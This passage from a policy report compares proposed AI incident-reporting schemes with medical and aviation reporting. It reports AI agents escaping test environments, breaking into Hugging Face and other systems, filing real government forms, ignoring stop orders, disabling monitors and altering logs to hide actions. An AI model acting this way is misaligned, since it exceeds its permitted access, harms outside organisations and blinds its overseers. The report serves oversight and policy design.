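| Notify the affected organization | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first, confidential report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on progress with repairs | 90 days |

The word "credible" suggests that the company should tell customers before it has confirmed that anyone took their data. The deadline for the public report is much more flexible. It is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints," according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a company facing a lawsuit could probably postpone the report.

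Members would also have to preserve evidence. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) mentions prompts, tool calls, logs, configurations, model and safeguard versions, human approvals and a complete timeline. These include most of what an investigator needs to rerun a case, so the requirement may be the most valuable part of the proposal for anyone studying misalignment.

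SAFE would analyze the reports for failures that recur across companies and recommend remedies. For instance, if agents had reached real systems by accident, it might recommend blocking network connections by default, listing the permitted targets, and stopping an agent automatically when its limits are unclear. Reviewers would also check whether an outside provider of cloud computing, testing, data or tools had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on.

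### SAFE applied to the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI does not belong to the alliance, but its timeline shows how the draft might have worked. The dates below allow four business days after staff noticed each event:

| What OpenAI staff noticed | Date | Report due | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the internet, some of them writing files to Hugging Face from accounts that weren't theirs | About May 26 | About June 1 | Probably, if the staff saw the files |
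| Agents moving through the research network | June 27 | July 2 | Only as a near miss |
| Agents in control of an internal service | July 5 | July 9 | Only as a near miss |
| Agents responsible for the break-in | July 20 | July 24 | Yes |

The first three reports would have arrived before the break-in began on July 11. After the May event, SAFE would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face as soon as possible, more than six weeks before the attack. However, OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether the team that saw agents on the internet also saw what those agents wrote to Hugging Face.

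Whether SAFE would cover the June and July events depends on how it defines a near miss. Its main categories concern other organizations' systems and confidential information, so an agent could misbehave inside its developer's network for weeks without falling under any of them. A narrow definition of near misses would leave out the warning signs that staff had the best chance to act on.

### The missing equivalent of NASA

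SAFE's supporters compare it with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but some of them describe that system inaccurately. The NASA analysts who work on it rely mainly on people's own accounts, while the NTSB handles accidents and flight recorders. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which announced the draft, describes the aviation system as a way to analyze and respond to "flight accidents." Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the software around an AI agent could serve as its flight recorder.

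SAFE would combine parts of both. Its duty to report and preserve records resembles an airline's obligations to the NTSB, while its confidential analysis is closer to NASA's work. The difference between records and confidential accounts matters because a log may include everything an agent did but not what its operators were thinking. An engineer could explain that the team let a test continue because of a release date, but SAFE is built around reports from organizations, which might leave that out.

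The pilot Gabriel Accascina, writing in CircleID, supports the comparison with aviation but says the draft has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial stake in the result. SAFE would let governments and standards bodies take part only as "non-controlling observers," and the draft gives no role to an international public institution.

Accascina, who previously worked for the United Nations, draws a lesson from the history of internet addresses. A 1998 US government paper led to private coordination of the system through an organization called ICANN, and the US did not finish handing over its oversight role until 2016. Accascina thinks private leadership was reasonable, but that leaving questions of legitimacy and international participation for later was a mistake. If SAFE's founders decide during a trial phase what counts as an incident, newcomers will find the definition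 hard to change.

Accascina wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, but does not want the UN to run SAFE, veto its decisions or read its confidential reports. SAFE would publish the lessons by default. A company could correct errors or point out a specific danger, but could not be the only judge of whether publication was safe.

The Linux Foundation, which took over the alliance on September 2, provides part of what Accascina wants. It is a nonprofit, and the draft would prevent any single company from controlling SAFE's findings. But technology companies fund the foundation, and members of the alliance would write the rules for their own reports. Funding alone doesn't determine whether a body is independent, since the FAA funds NASA's system.

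### Immunity and near misses

SAFE would give companies no formal legal protection. TinyFish's newsletter article *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes a clause under which "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights," and points out that a victim's lawyers could demand the records a member had preserved. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and people want to share. The alliance expects companies to take part because they already exchange information about cyberattacks, but those exchanges mostly concern attacks by outsiders. A SAFE report would often describe what a company's own agent did to someone else, which is much more embarrassing and could lead to a lawsuit.

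One remedy would be to offer AI companies a waiver like the one pilots receive. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, thought it would be hard to persuade legislators and voters to accept this after so many companies had disclosed escapes. Flores also cited ROME, an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall caught its escape, but the team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, then traced the activity to its own agent by comparing timestamps. The public learned of this only because the company mentioned it as an anecdote in a long technical paper.

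Flores asked what SAFE could offer when an overseer of AI depends entirely on what companies choose to reveal. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common system of record where none exists. That is true, but a common system doesn't give companies a reason to add embarrassing entries.

The lack of protection probably matters most for near misses. After a break-in, the victim already has evidence and a reason to sue, so a confidential report adds little to the company's legal risk. After a near miss, outsiders may not know that anything happened, and the report could be how they find out. Yet reports of near misses may be the most useful. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explains that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. A near miss also leaves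 no software patch to publish, so the existing channels for reporting security flaws don't suit it. Members would have a duty to report some near misses, but SAFE would have trouble detecting when a member failed to report one.

### SAFE after the summer

SAFE was still a proposal when the Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed SAFE as the current request for comments, and the alliance does not appear to have adopted or launched it by early December 2026.

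Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French AI developer Mistral were members in September, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. SAFE would therefore have no authority over the two companies whose disclosures prompted it. It could still learn something about their models, because companies that use AI systems may also join. A bank whose agent ran on Claude, for example, could report what the agent did, but it would not know about Anthropic's internal tests, where the summer's attacks took place.

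### FLARE-AI

On July 1, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a free system that lets anyone, including people who belong to no organization, report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). A reporter fills in one form, which FLARE-AI is meant to send to everyone who needs to see it.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build a reporting system meant to keep people from telling only one company about a flaw that affects many. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that dozens of products may inherit a flaw from the same underlying model.

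FLARE-AI grew out of a proposal by 34 authors, described in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). The proposal called for a standard report form, rewards for finding flaws, a central body to coordinate reports, and legal wording that developers could adopt to protect researchers acting in good faith. FLARE-AI provides a form and a way to route it, but only developers can promise not to sue those researchers.

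*FLARE-AI*, the paper behind the system, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and drew on feedback from 49 experts. It found recurring problems with how people locate the right form, what the form covers, what information it collects and how recipients coordinate. Another problem is strict liability, where the law punishes an act whatever its purpose. For instance, someone who discovers that a model produces sexual images of children may commit a crime by saving one as evidence.

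FLARE-AI sets no reporting deadline and accepts reports of incidents that caused no harm. A user whose agent ignored an order to stop could report it without deciding whether the agent was misaligned or confused. The main limitation is that most users see only released products, but all of OpenAI's warning signs before the Hugging Face attack came from internal tests. At launch, FLARE-AI was also only a demonstration, and few organizations had agreed to receive its reports.

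If it succeeds, it could attract more reports than its recipients can use. An article on traeai raises this concern, and sending each report to many recipients could make it worse. Suppose a false report costs each reader 1 unit of time, and a real one brings a net benefit of 99 to each company that has the flaw. With one recipient, the decision rule from the start of this report gives a threshold of 1%. With ten recipients that all have the flaw, costs and benefits both rise tenfold and the threshold stays at 1%. But if only one of the ten has it, a false report costs 10 and a real one brings 99 − 9 = 90, so the threshold is

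10 / (90 + 10) = 10%.

Sending a report to more companies is therefore worthwhile only if they are likely to share the problem.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes large AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information about threats to their models, weaknesses in them and dangerous new capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and the information goes only to other members, not to regulators or the public. Companies can share information before any harm or incident has occurred. For instance, one could warn the others that its latest model had become good at escaping from test environments.

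The agreement is further along than SAFE because companies have signed it. But outsiders can't tell whether members share their most embarrassing cases, and the people most at risk may not be members. OpenAI belongs to the Forum but hasn't joined SAFE, which Hugging Face helped write. Hugging Face isn't a member of the Forum. Neither arrangement would have obliged OpenAI to warn Hugging Face in May.

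### Government and international proposals

In mid-2026, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill in the US House that would create a government-run counterpart to FLARE-AI. According to traeai, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database. FLARE-AI's leaders think this would encourage developers to fix problems and help users compare the safety of different systems. A federal database might also carry more authority than a form that researchers run.

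A supporter of a federal incident database suggested combining mandatory and voluntary reporting in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. American aviation also has both kinds of reporting, but its mandatory list includes many events that hurt nobody. Under this proposal, OpenAI would not have had to report any of the Hugging Face incident unless it counted as a disruption of critical infrastructure.

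The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, is developing a common format for reports of AI incidents and hazards. The standards bodies ETSI (European) and ISO (international) are considering building on it, according to *When it comes to AI incidents*. The format would make it easier to combine reports from different countries, but it would not by itself require anyone to file reports.

The same article warns that the format lacks information that security teams need, and distinguishes accidents from security incidents, which an attacker causes on purpose. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither category well, because it was plainly a security incident for the victim, but no person had decided to attack. If reporters had to choose between "accident" and "attack" on a form, they would have to judge the agents' aims early, which SAFE's rule on intent is designed to avoid.

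The 2026 escalation framework from the start of this report deals with a later decision, whether an incident needs an international response. It uses a flowchart of eight criteria drawn from California's law, the European rules and other industries. A reviewer first checks whether the event is in scope, then whether it is one of a few threats, such as stolen model weights, that justify immediate escalation. For other events, the reviewer assesses how severe the harm was. The result is a full international mobilization, an alert that offers information or support, or no action.

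The designers tested the flowchart on ten documented incidents, and on altered versions of them, to find cases it would miss or misclassify. It is still a research proposal, and it can only classify incidents that somebody has already reported. But it shows that a system can set a high threshold of harm for most events and require no harm for a few.

### What a reporter must believe

None of these designs requires a reporter to believe that a model is misaligned. They differ in what else the reporter must believe, starting here with the least demanding:

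| What the reporter must believe | Design |
|---|---|
| An AI system has a flaw, or other developers should know about a threat or capability | FLARE-AI; Frontier Model Forum agreement |
| An agent that is still probing a live target may lack authorization | SAFE |
| An event could have caused harm | SAFE's near-miss rule; voluntary part of the split federal system |
| There is credible evidence that customers' data was exposed | SAFE's 72-hour notice |
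| An AI system got into another organization's system without authorization, for whatever reason | SAFE |
| One of a few listed dangers has appeared, even if nobody is hurt yet | Immediate branch of the escalation framework; weapons threats in the split federal system |
| Someone has died, or serious harm has occurred | Rest of the escalation framework; rest of the mandatory federal list |

The least demanding designs are all voluntary. Suppose an agent openly switches off its developer's monitor during an internal project, finishes its work and touches nothing outside the company. The developer could tell the other members of the Frontier Model Forum about the event, and an employee could report it through FLARE-AI, though doing so might breach a confidentiality agreement. Of the mandatory designs, only SAFE might require a report, and only if the developer had joined and the final rules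 counted the event as a near miss.

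## What carries over from medicine and aviation to AI

Regulators in medicine and aviation differ widely on what to report and how sure a reporter must be. The table compares five of their systems with the state AI laws. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 American reporting systems and found that formal liability protections mostly cover voluntary reports.

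| System | Event | Certainty | Reporter | Recipient | Protection | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved medicines | Harm after taking a drug | Suspicion, which the rules presume | Companies must report; most doctors and patients may | Drug regulator | A report is not an admission; US clinicians have a liability shield | Most side effects go unreported |
| US drug trials | Serious, unexpected illness in a participant | Some evidence that the drug caused it | Sponsor | FDA and investigators | A report is not an admission | Most reports are uninformative |
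| US aviation, voluntary | Anything that may have made flying less safe | Belief | Anyone | NASA | Confidentiality and a limited waiver of penalties | NASA can't order repairs, so some hazards persist |
| US aviation, mandatory | Accident or listed incident | The event happened, whatever its cause | Aircraft operator | NTSB | None in the rule | The list omits some dangers |
| US medical devices | Serious harm, or a malfunction that could cause it next time | The device may have contributed, or the danger is "not remote" | Mainly the manufacturer | FDA | A report is not an admission | User errors that hurt nobody escape, even if a confusing design caused them |
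| State AI laws | Injury, mass harm, or deception that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | Discovery or reasonable belief | Frontier developer | State office | California keeps reports out of public records | California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in |

The argument for copying the older systems has four premises, each of which holds only partly for AI: serious failures give early signs, people close to the system can recognize those signs, somebody can combine the reports and act on them, and a false alarm does less harm than a missed case.

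### Early signs before serious harm

The crashes of TWA Flight 514 and the Lion Air 737 MAX each followed a near miss of the same kind.

Similar sequences occur in AI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them. If somebody had noticed and reported the May filings, Anthropic could have blocked the route before August.

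These examples all look back from a known failure, which makes early signs seem more reliable than they are. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, so most near misses don't lead to harm. They also cite research showing that reducing near misses can reduce harm. That is a better reason to collect reports of near misses, because it doesn't depend on guessing which one will precede a disaster.

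Some failures may come without warning. If a model has never controlled a bank account, its past behavior reveals little about what it would do with one, and a developer can give that control to thousands of copies on the same day.

### Recognizing the signs

A doctor who sees liver failure knows something is wrong even without knowing the cause, but engineers watching an AI agent may not realize that anything is wrong. OpenAI's staff saw activity in June that looked normal for a hacking test, and each task that GPT-6 Astra failed looked like an ordinary failure. Gailmard and colleagues warn that reporting works only if reporters can tell when a reportable event has occurred. They recommend clear criteria, with heavier duties for organizations that have more technical skill and more access to a model's outputs.

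Users sometimes notice what a developer has missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release and withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue for a permanent system that collects reports from the people an AI system affects and looks for patterns in them.

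The complaints succeeded partly because they spread well on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed how many people agreed. At about the same time, Reddit users described people who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, but their posts drew no comparable response. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect this was because the posts appeared as individual stories, though they concede that the delusions were also harder to fix than a bad update.

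Public reports can therefore reveal a change that many people experience. They are no help with a model that only its developer has used.

### Combining reports and acting on them

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a way to find out from reports alone which groups a product harms most. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the people exposed but 50% of the reports, a ratio of 2.5. The group may simply report more readily. Let b be the most that its number of reports per harmful event could exceed the average. Then

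group's risk ÷ average risk ≥ 2.5 ÷ b.

If b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least twice the average.

The method repeats the comparison after every report, and it requires stronger evidence than a single test would because frequent checks make a fluke more likely. The researchers replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran three versions of the test with three different cut-offs. Every run flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, between February 22 and April 20, 2021. Researchers had originally confirmed the pattern with much more data, but the designers of the replay had the large advantage of already knowing which illness to look for.

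The same calculation could compare versions of an AI agent. If a new version handled 20% of sessions but accounted for half of the reports that an agent had ignored an order to stop, the ratio would again be 2.5. A developer can count its sessions exactly, whereas drug regulators often have to estimate how many people took a medicine. Outsiders usually don't have these counts, and Gailmard and colleagues list missing usage data among the unsolved problems for an AI reporting system.

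Finding a pattern in reports doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from these findings. The FAA's handling of the helicopter route near Washington was a deadly example of the same problem.

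The institutions that receive reports about AI are still developing. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, which it could do only because it has legal powers. According to Hoefer, a White House task force told American developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, then asked an official to design a disclosure process. Of the four premises, the one about recipients currently has the least support in the United States.

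### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm about a medicine can harm patients who stop taking it. A confidential notice about an internal AI test doesn't carry that risk, though it takes some staff time to send and review and may delay an experiment.

Waiting can also do harm. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before its investigation ended, as Fischer and Presta describe. A two-line message in the first week might have contained mistakes, but it is hard to see how they could have harmed Australia more than the month of silence did.

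This premise holds when notices are short, confidential, and few enough for someone to read. It fails if useless reports pile up, as they did in US drug trials, or if the news covers every notice.

### The dispute over mandatory triggers

Arnold and Llerena think the state laws put proof and reporting in the wrong order. Developers know far more than governments about what their models do, and reports are meant to narrow that gap. Yet when nobody has been hurt, the laws require companies to establish deception and increased risk before they have to report. Because the report can be so short, Arnold and Llerena argue that a low threshold would add little burden, and that legislators could save the narrow definitions for disclosures that take more work.

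The proposed rules would require reports of stolen models and loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. They would also cover unexpected findings, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. An agency would revise the list as officials learned more, and could investigate when a short notice wasn't enough.

In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum accepts mandatory reports for precisely defined serious incidents but would leave near misses and weaker warnings to voluntary exchanges. It expects that under a broad duty to report, important cases would get lost among trivial ones, and companies would interpret loose wording differently, so nobody could compare their reports. It also fears that companies would share less with each other if what they shared could create a legal duty to report.

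The Forum's members are the companies that a broader reporting duty would bind, and the Forum published its brief two months before the Hugging Face break-in. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published that September, takes the opposite position and recommends making near misses reportable, including those in training, testing and internal use.

The drug trials support the Forum's worry that important reports will be lost among useless ones, but the problem there came more from a vague standard than from the inclusion of harmless events. Almost any illness could meet the standard, and sponsors risked more by staying silent than by sending a useless report. American aviation requires reports of many harmless events without creating that incentive, because airlines can check each event against a list.

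That distinction also exposes a weakness in Arnold and Llerena's proposal. Researchers who test new models see unexpected behavior all the time, so a duty to report "unexpected" findings could mean almost anything. Vague duties can also produce too few reports. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers responded when the rules didn't make clear which defect documents they had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered the regulator's questions in confusing language, or insisted that the faults had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for those faults.

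The fear that mandatory rules will discourage voluntary sharing has less support. NASA receives about 12,000 voluntary reports a month even though airlines must also report listed incidents to the NTSB. Pilots stayed away from the FAA's own program in 1975 because they distrusted an agency that could punish them. But AI companies have no protection like the pilots' waiver, so the Forum's narrower point about shared information is worth addressing. A law could start the reporting period when a company observes suspicious behavior in its own systems, and bar officials from using what the company tells other companies as evidence against it.

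Voluntary channels also have a poor record outside aviation. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American railroads, modeled on its aviation system, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would do much better. AI developers compete fiercely and have almost no unions, while unions help run some of aviation's programs.

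The Forum says its own agreement has led to safety improvements at member companies. Outsiders can't easily check this, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use the agreement were unclear. Google, a Forum member, took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

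As a compromise, Gailmard and colleagues propose mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, with a wider duty once the recipient can handle more reports. The severe events include security breaches and malicious behavior by a model, so the duty to report could sometimes apply before anyone is injured.

On this evidence, Arnold and Llerena are right that a first report shouldn't require harm or proof of deception, and the Forum is right to insist on precise triggers. A short list of observable acts would meet both demands, but a looser channel is still necessary for reporting strange behavior that nobody had thought to list.

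### Companies that report on themselves

Drug companies hold much of the evidence about their products, but doctors and patients see the side effects firsthand. In aviation, several groups often see the same event. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's databases. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied details that other reporters had left out.

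When a model misbehaves during an internal test, usually only its developer can see it, so outside investigators need the developer's permission to study what happened. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study events from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local.

One advantage of concentration is that a regulator can inspect five companies more thoroughly than 5,000. But this advantage applies mainly to the most advanced models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. It also cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that AI models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer monitors a model that strangers run on their own computers, so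 a duty on developers would miss such cases.

### Hidden behavior, identical copies and reruns

Doctors overlook many side effects, but an AI model, unlike a drug, may be able to hide evidence of what it did. This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each take 100 unauthorized actions. Monitors catch 60 of the first model's actions but only 6 of the second's, because the second is better at altering logs. The second model would look ten times safer if judged by reports alone. Similarly, if reports fall after an update, the model could be behaving better or hiding more. Developers can narrow the possibilities by staging misbehavior and measuring how much of it their monitors catch.

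A single case can also reveal more about an AI model than about a drug. One patient's liver failure may depend on that person's genes or other medicines. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so one well-documented case shows that all the copies could do the same thing in the same situation. A fault that appears in one of every 100,000 sessions will appear about 100 times a day if the model runs 10 million sessions a day.

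However, the case doesn't show how often the situation arises. Identical copies can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were reading the same messages, so their actions are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

Investigators can often rerun an AI case, though a model that recognizes the test may behave differently. Being able to rerun a case makes an uncertain first report easier to justify than in medicine, where a reviewer may never learn what would have happened without the drug. It also makes the records more valuable than the first description. GovAI therefore wants the rules to specify which data developers must keep and to require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent that took it.

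### When a duty rewards not looking

A company can report only what it knows, and it may prefer to discover less if each discovery leads to legal work and bad publicity.

A simple model with invented numbers shows when this happens. Let m be the yearly cost of a monitor, n the number of problems it finds, v the value to the company of catching each one, and k the cost to the company of reporting it. Buying the monitor pays if

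n × (v − k) > m.

Suppose the monitor costs $100,000 and finds four problems a year, each worth $40,000 to catch. Without a reporting duty, catching them is worth $160,000 to the company, so it buys the monitor. If each report costs the company $20,000, that value falls to 4 × $20,000 = $80,000, which is less than the monitor costs, so the company does better without it. The regulator then receives no reports, and nobody fixes the problems.

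Arnold and Llerena identify this incentive in laws that require a company to report the results of its risk assessments but set no minimum standard for those assessments. The company can avoid bad results by assessing less, or less carefully. Problems can go unseen until somebody looks. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, other developers soon found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

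Wei and Heim note that regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make their own oversight look bad. This is another reason to have a body like NASA collect the reports.

A duty to report can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies improved their security. Stolen data may come to light even if the company doesn't look for it, so not looking protects a company less than it does with an internal AI test.

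Requiring a minimum level of monitoring would address the problem most directly. A rule could require developers to record everything done by agents that can reach the internet or shared systems, and to test their monitors regularly. It could also treat developers as knowing whatever the required monitoring would have shown. Similarly, the deadline for the pilots' penalty waiver can run from the date when a pilot should have known of a violation.

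Pooled reports would lower k. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that companies could combine and anonymize, so that nobody suffers for having found a problem. The reports should include how many sessions each company ran and what share it monitored. Otherwise a company that found nothing after checking 2% of its sessions would look as safe as one that found nothing after checking all of them. The reports could name each company in the monitoring figures while keeping the incidents anonymous.

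If outsiders could report problems, companies would benefit less from staying ignorant of them, because someone else might reveal them. These outside reporters would need protection, and they currently have little. SB 53 gives outside evaluators of a model no protection from retaliation if they report a danger, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. GovAI also proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and testing a safe harbor (limited legal protection) for companies that report early and candidly.

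Someone has to run a system for collecting reports from the public, and Dai, Raji and colleagues find drawbacks in each candidate. The developer can fix a fault at once, but it may ignore the reports or keep the findings to itself. A business that uses the model, such as a hospital, can press the developer for changes. An independent group can bring public pressure, but many such projects depend on grants and close when the money runs out. Public reports are noisy and one-sided, and organized campaigns can distort them.

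### A tiered example

Automated monitors can flag far more events than people can read. Singer and colleagues say California has to decide early how to sort incident information, because this is one of the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

The design below combines a short list of mandatory events with pooled reports of everything else. All the numbers are invented. Five developers together run 50 million agent sessions a month, and their monitors flag 50,000 of them, or one in 1,000. Of the flagged sessions, 40 are real cases of misalignment, though nobody knows which.

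| Tier | What belongs in it | What the company does | Events a month | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set aside | Software matches the flag to a known harmless pattern | Counts it | 48,000 | 4 |
| 2. Explained | Staff find an ordinary explanation | Records the reason | 1,800 | 6 |
| 3. Pooled | Staff can't explain the event, but it isn't on the list | Describes it in one line of a quarterly report | 180 | 19 |
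| 4. Notice | A listed act, such as reaching the internet without permission, taking control of a service, disabling a monitor or altering a log | Sends a short confidential notice within 72 hours and preserves the records | 18 | 10 |
| 5. Urgent | The agent has affected an outsider, or staff can't stop it | Warns officials and anyone affected within 24 hours | 2 | 1 |

A listed act belongs in tier 4 even if staff think they can explain it. Eight of the 18 notices therefore concern bugs, unclear instructions and other ordinary failures. Only one of OpenAI's main warning signs, the June alert, would have gone into the pooled report instead of a notice.

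Staff at the five companies read 2,000 flags a month. At 15 minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or 100 per company. Officials receive 20 notices a month, about one every working day, and 11 of them (55%) concern real cases. If the companies forwarded every flag, including those staff don't read, officials would receive about 2,400 every working day, more than four times what NASA's analysts handle, and only one in 1,250 would concern a real case.

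Tier 3 contains more real cases than tiers 4 and 5 combined. About 11% of its entries are real, so under the decision rule used throughout, an individual notice would be worthwhile if catching a real case did more than about 8.5 times as much good as a false report does harm. Tier 3 would then add about nine notices every working day. Gailmard and colleagues' advice to begin narrowly suggests that a new office might start without these notices and ask for them once it had enough staff.

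Ten of the 40 real cases never reach officials at all, because software or staff wrongly dismiss them. Spot checks would rarely reveal this. An auditor who read 500 of the 48,000 discarded flags each month would expect to find

4 × 500 ÷ 48,000 ≈ 0.04

real cases, or about one every two years. Planting known cases works much better. If an auditor secretly added 200 staged episodes of misbehavior and the software set aside 20 of them, the auditor would learn within a month that it misses about 10%. The true figure could be higher, since a model that is trying to hide may be harder to catch than an auditor's imitation of one.
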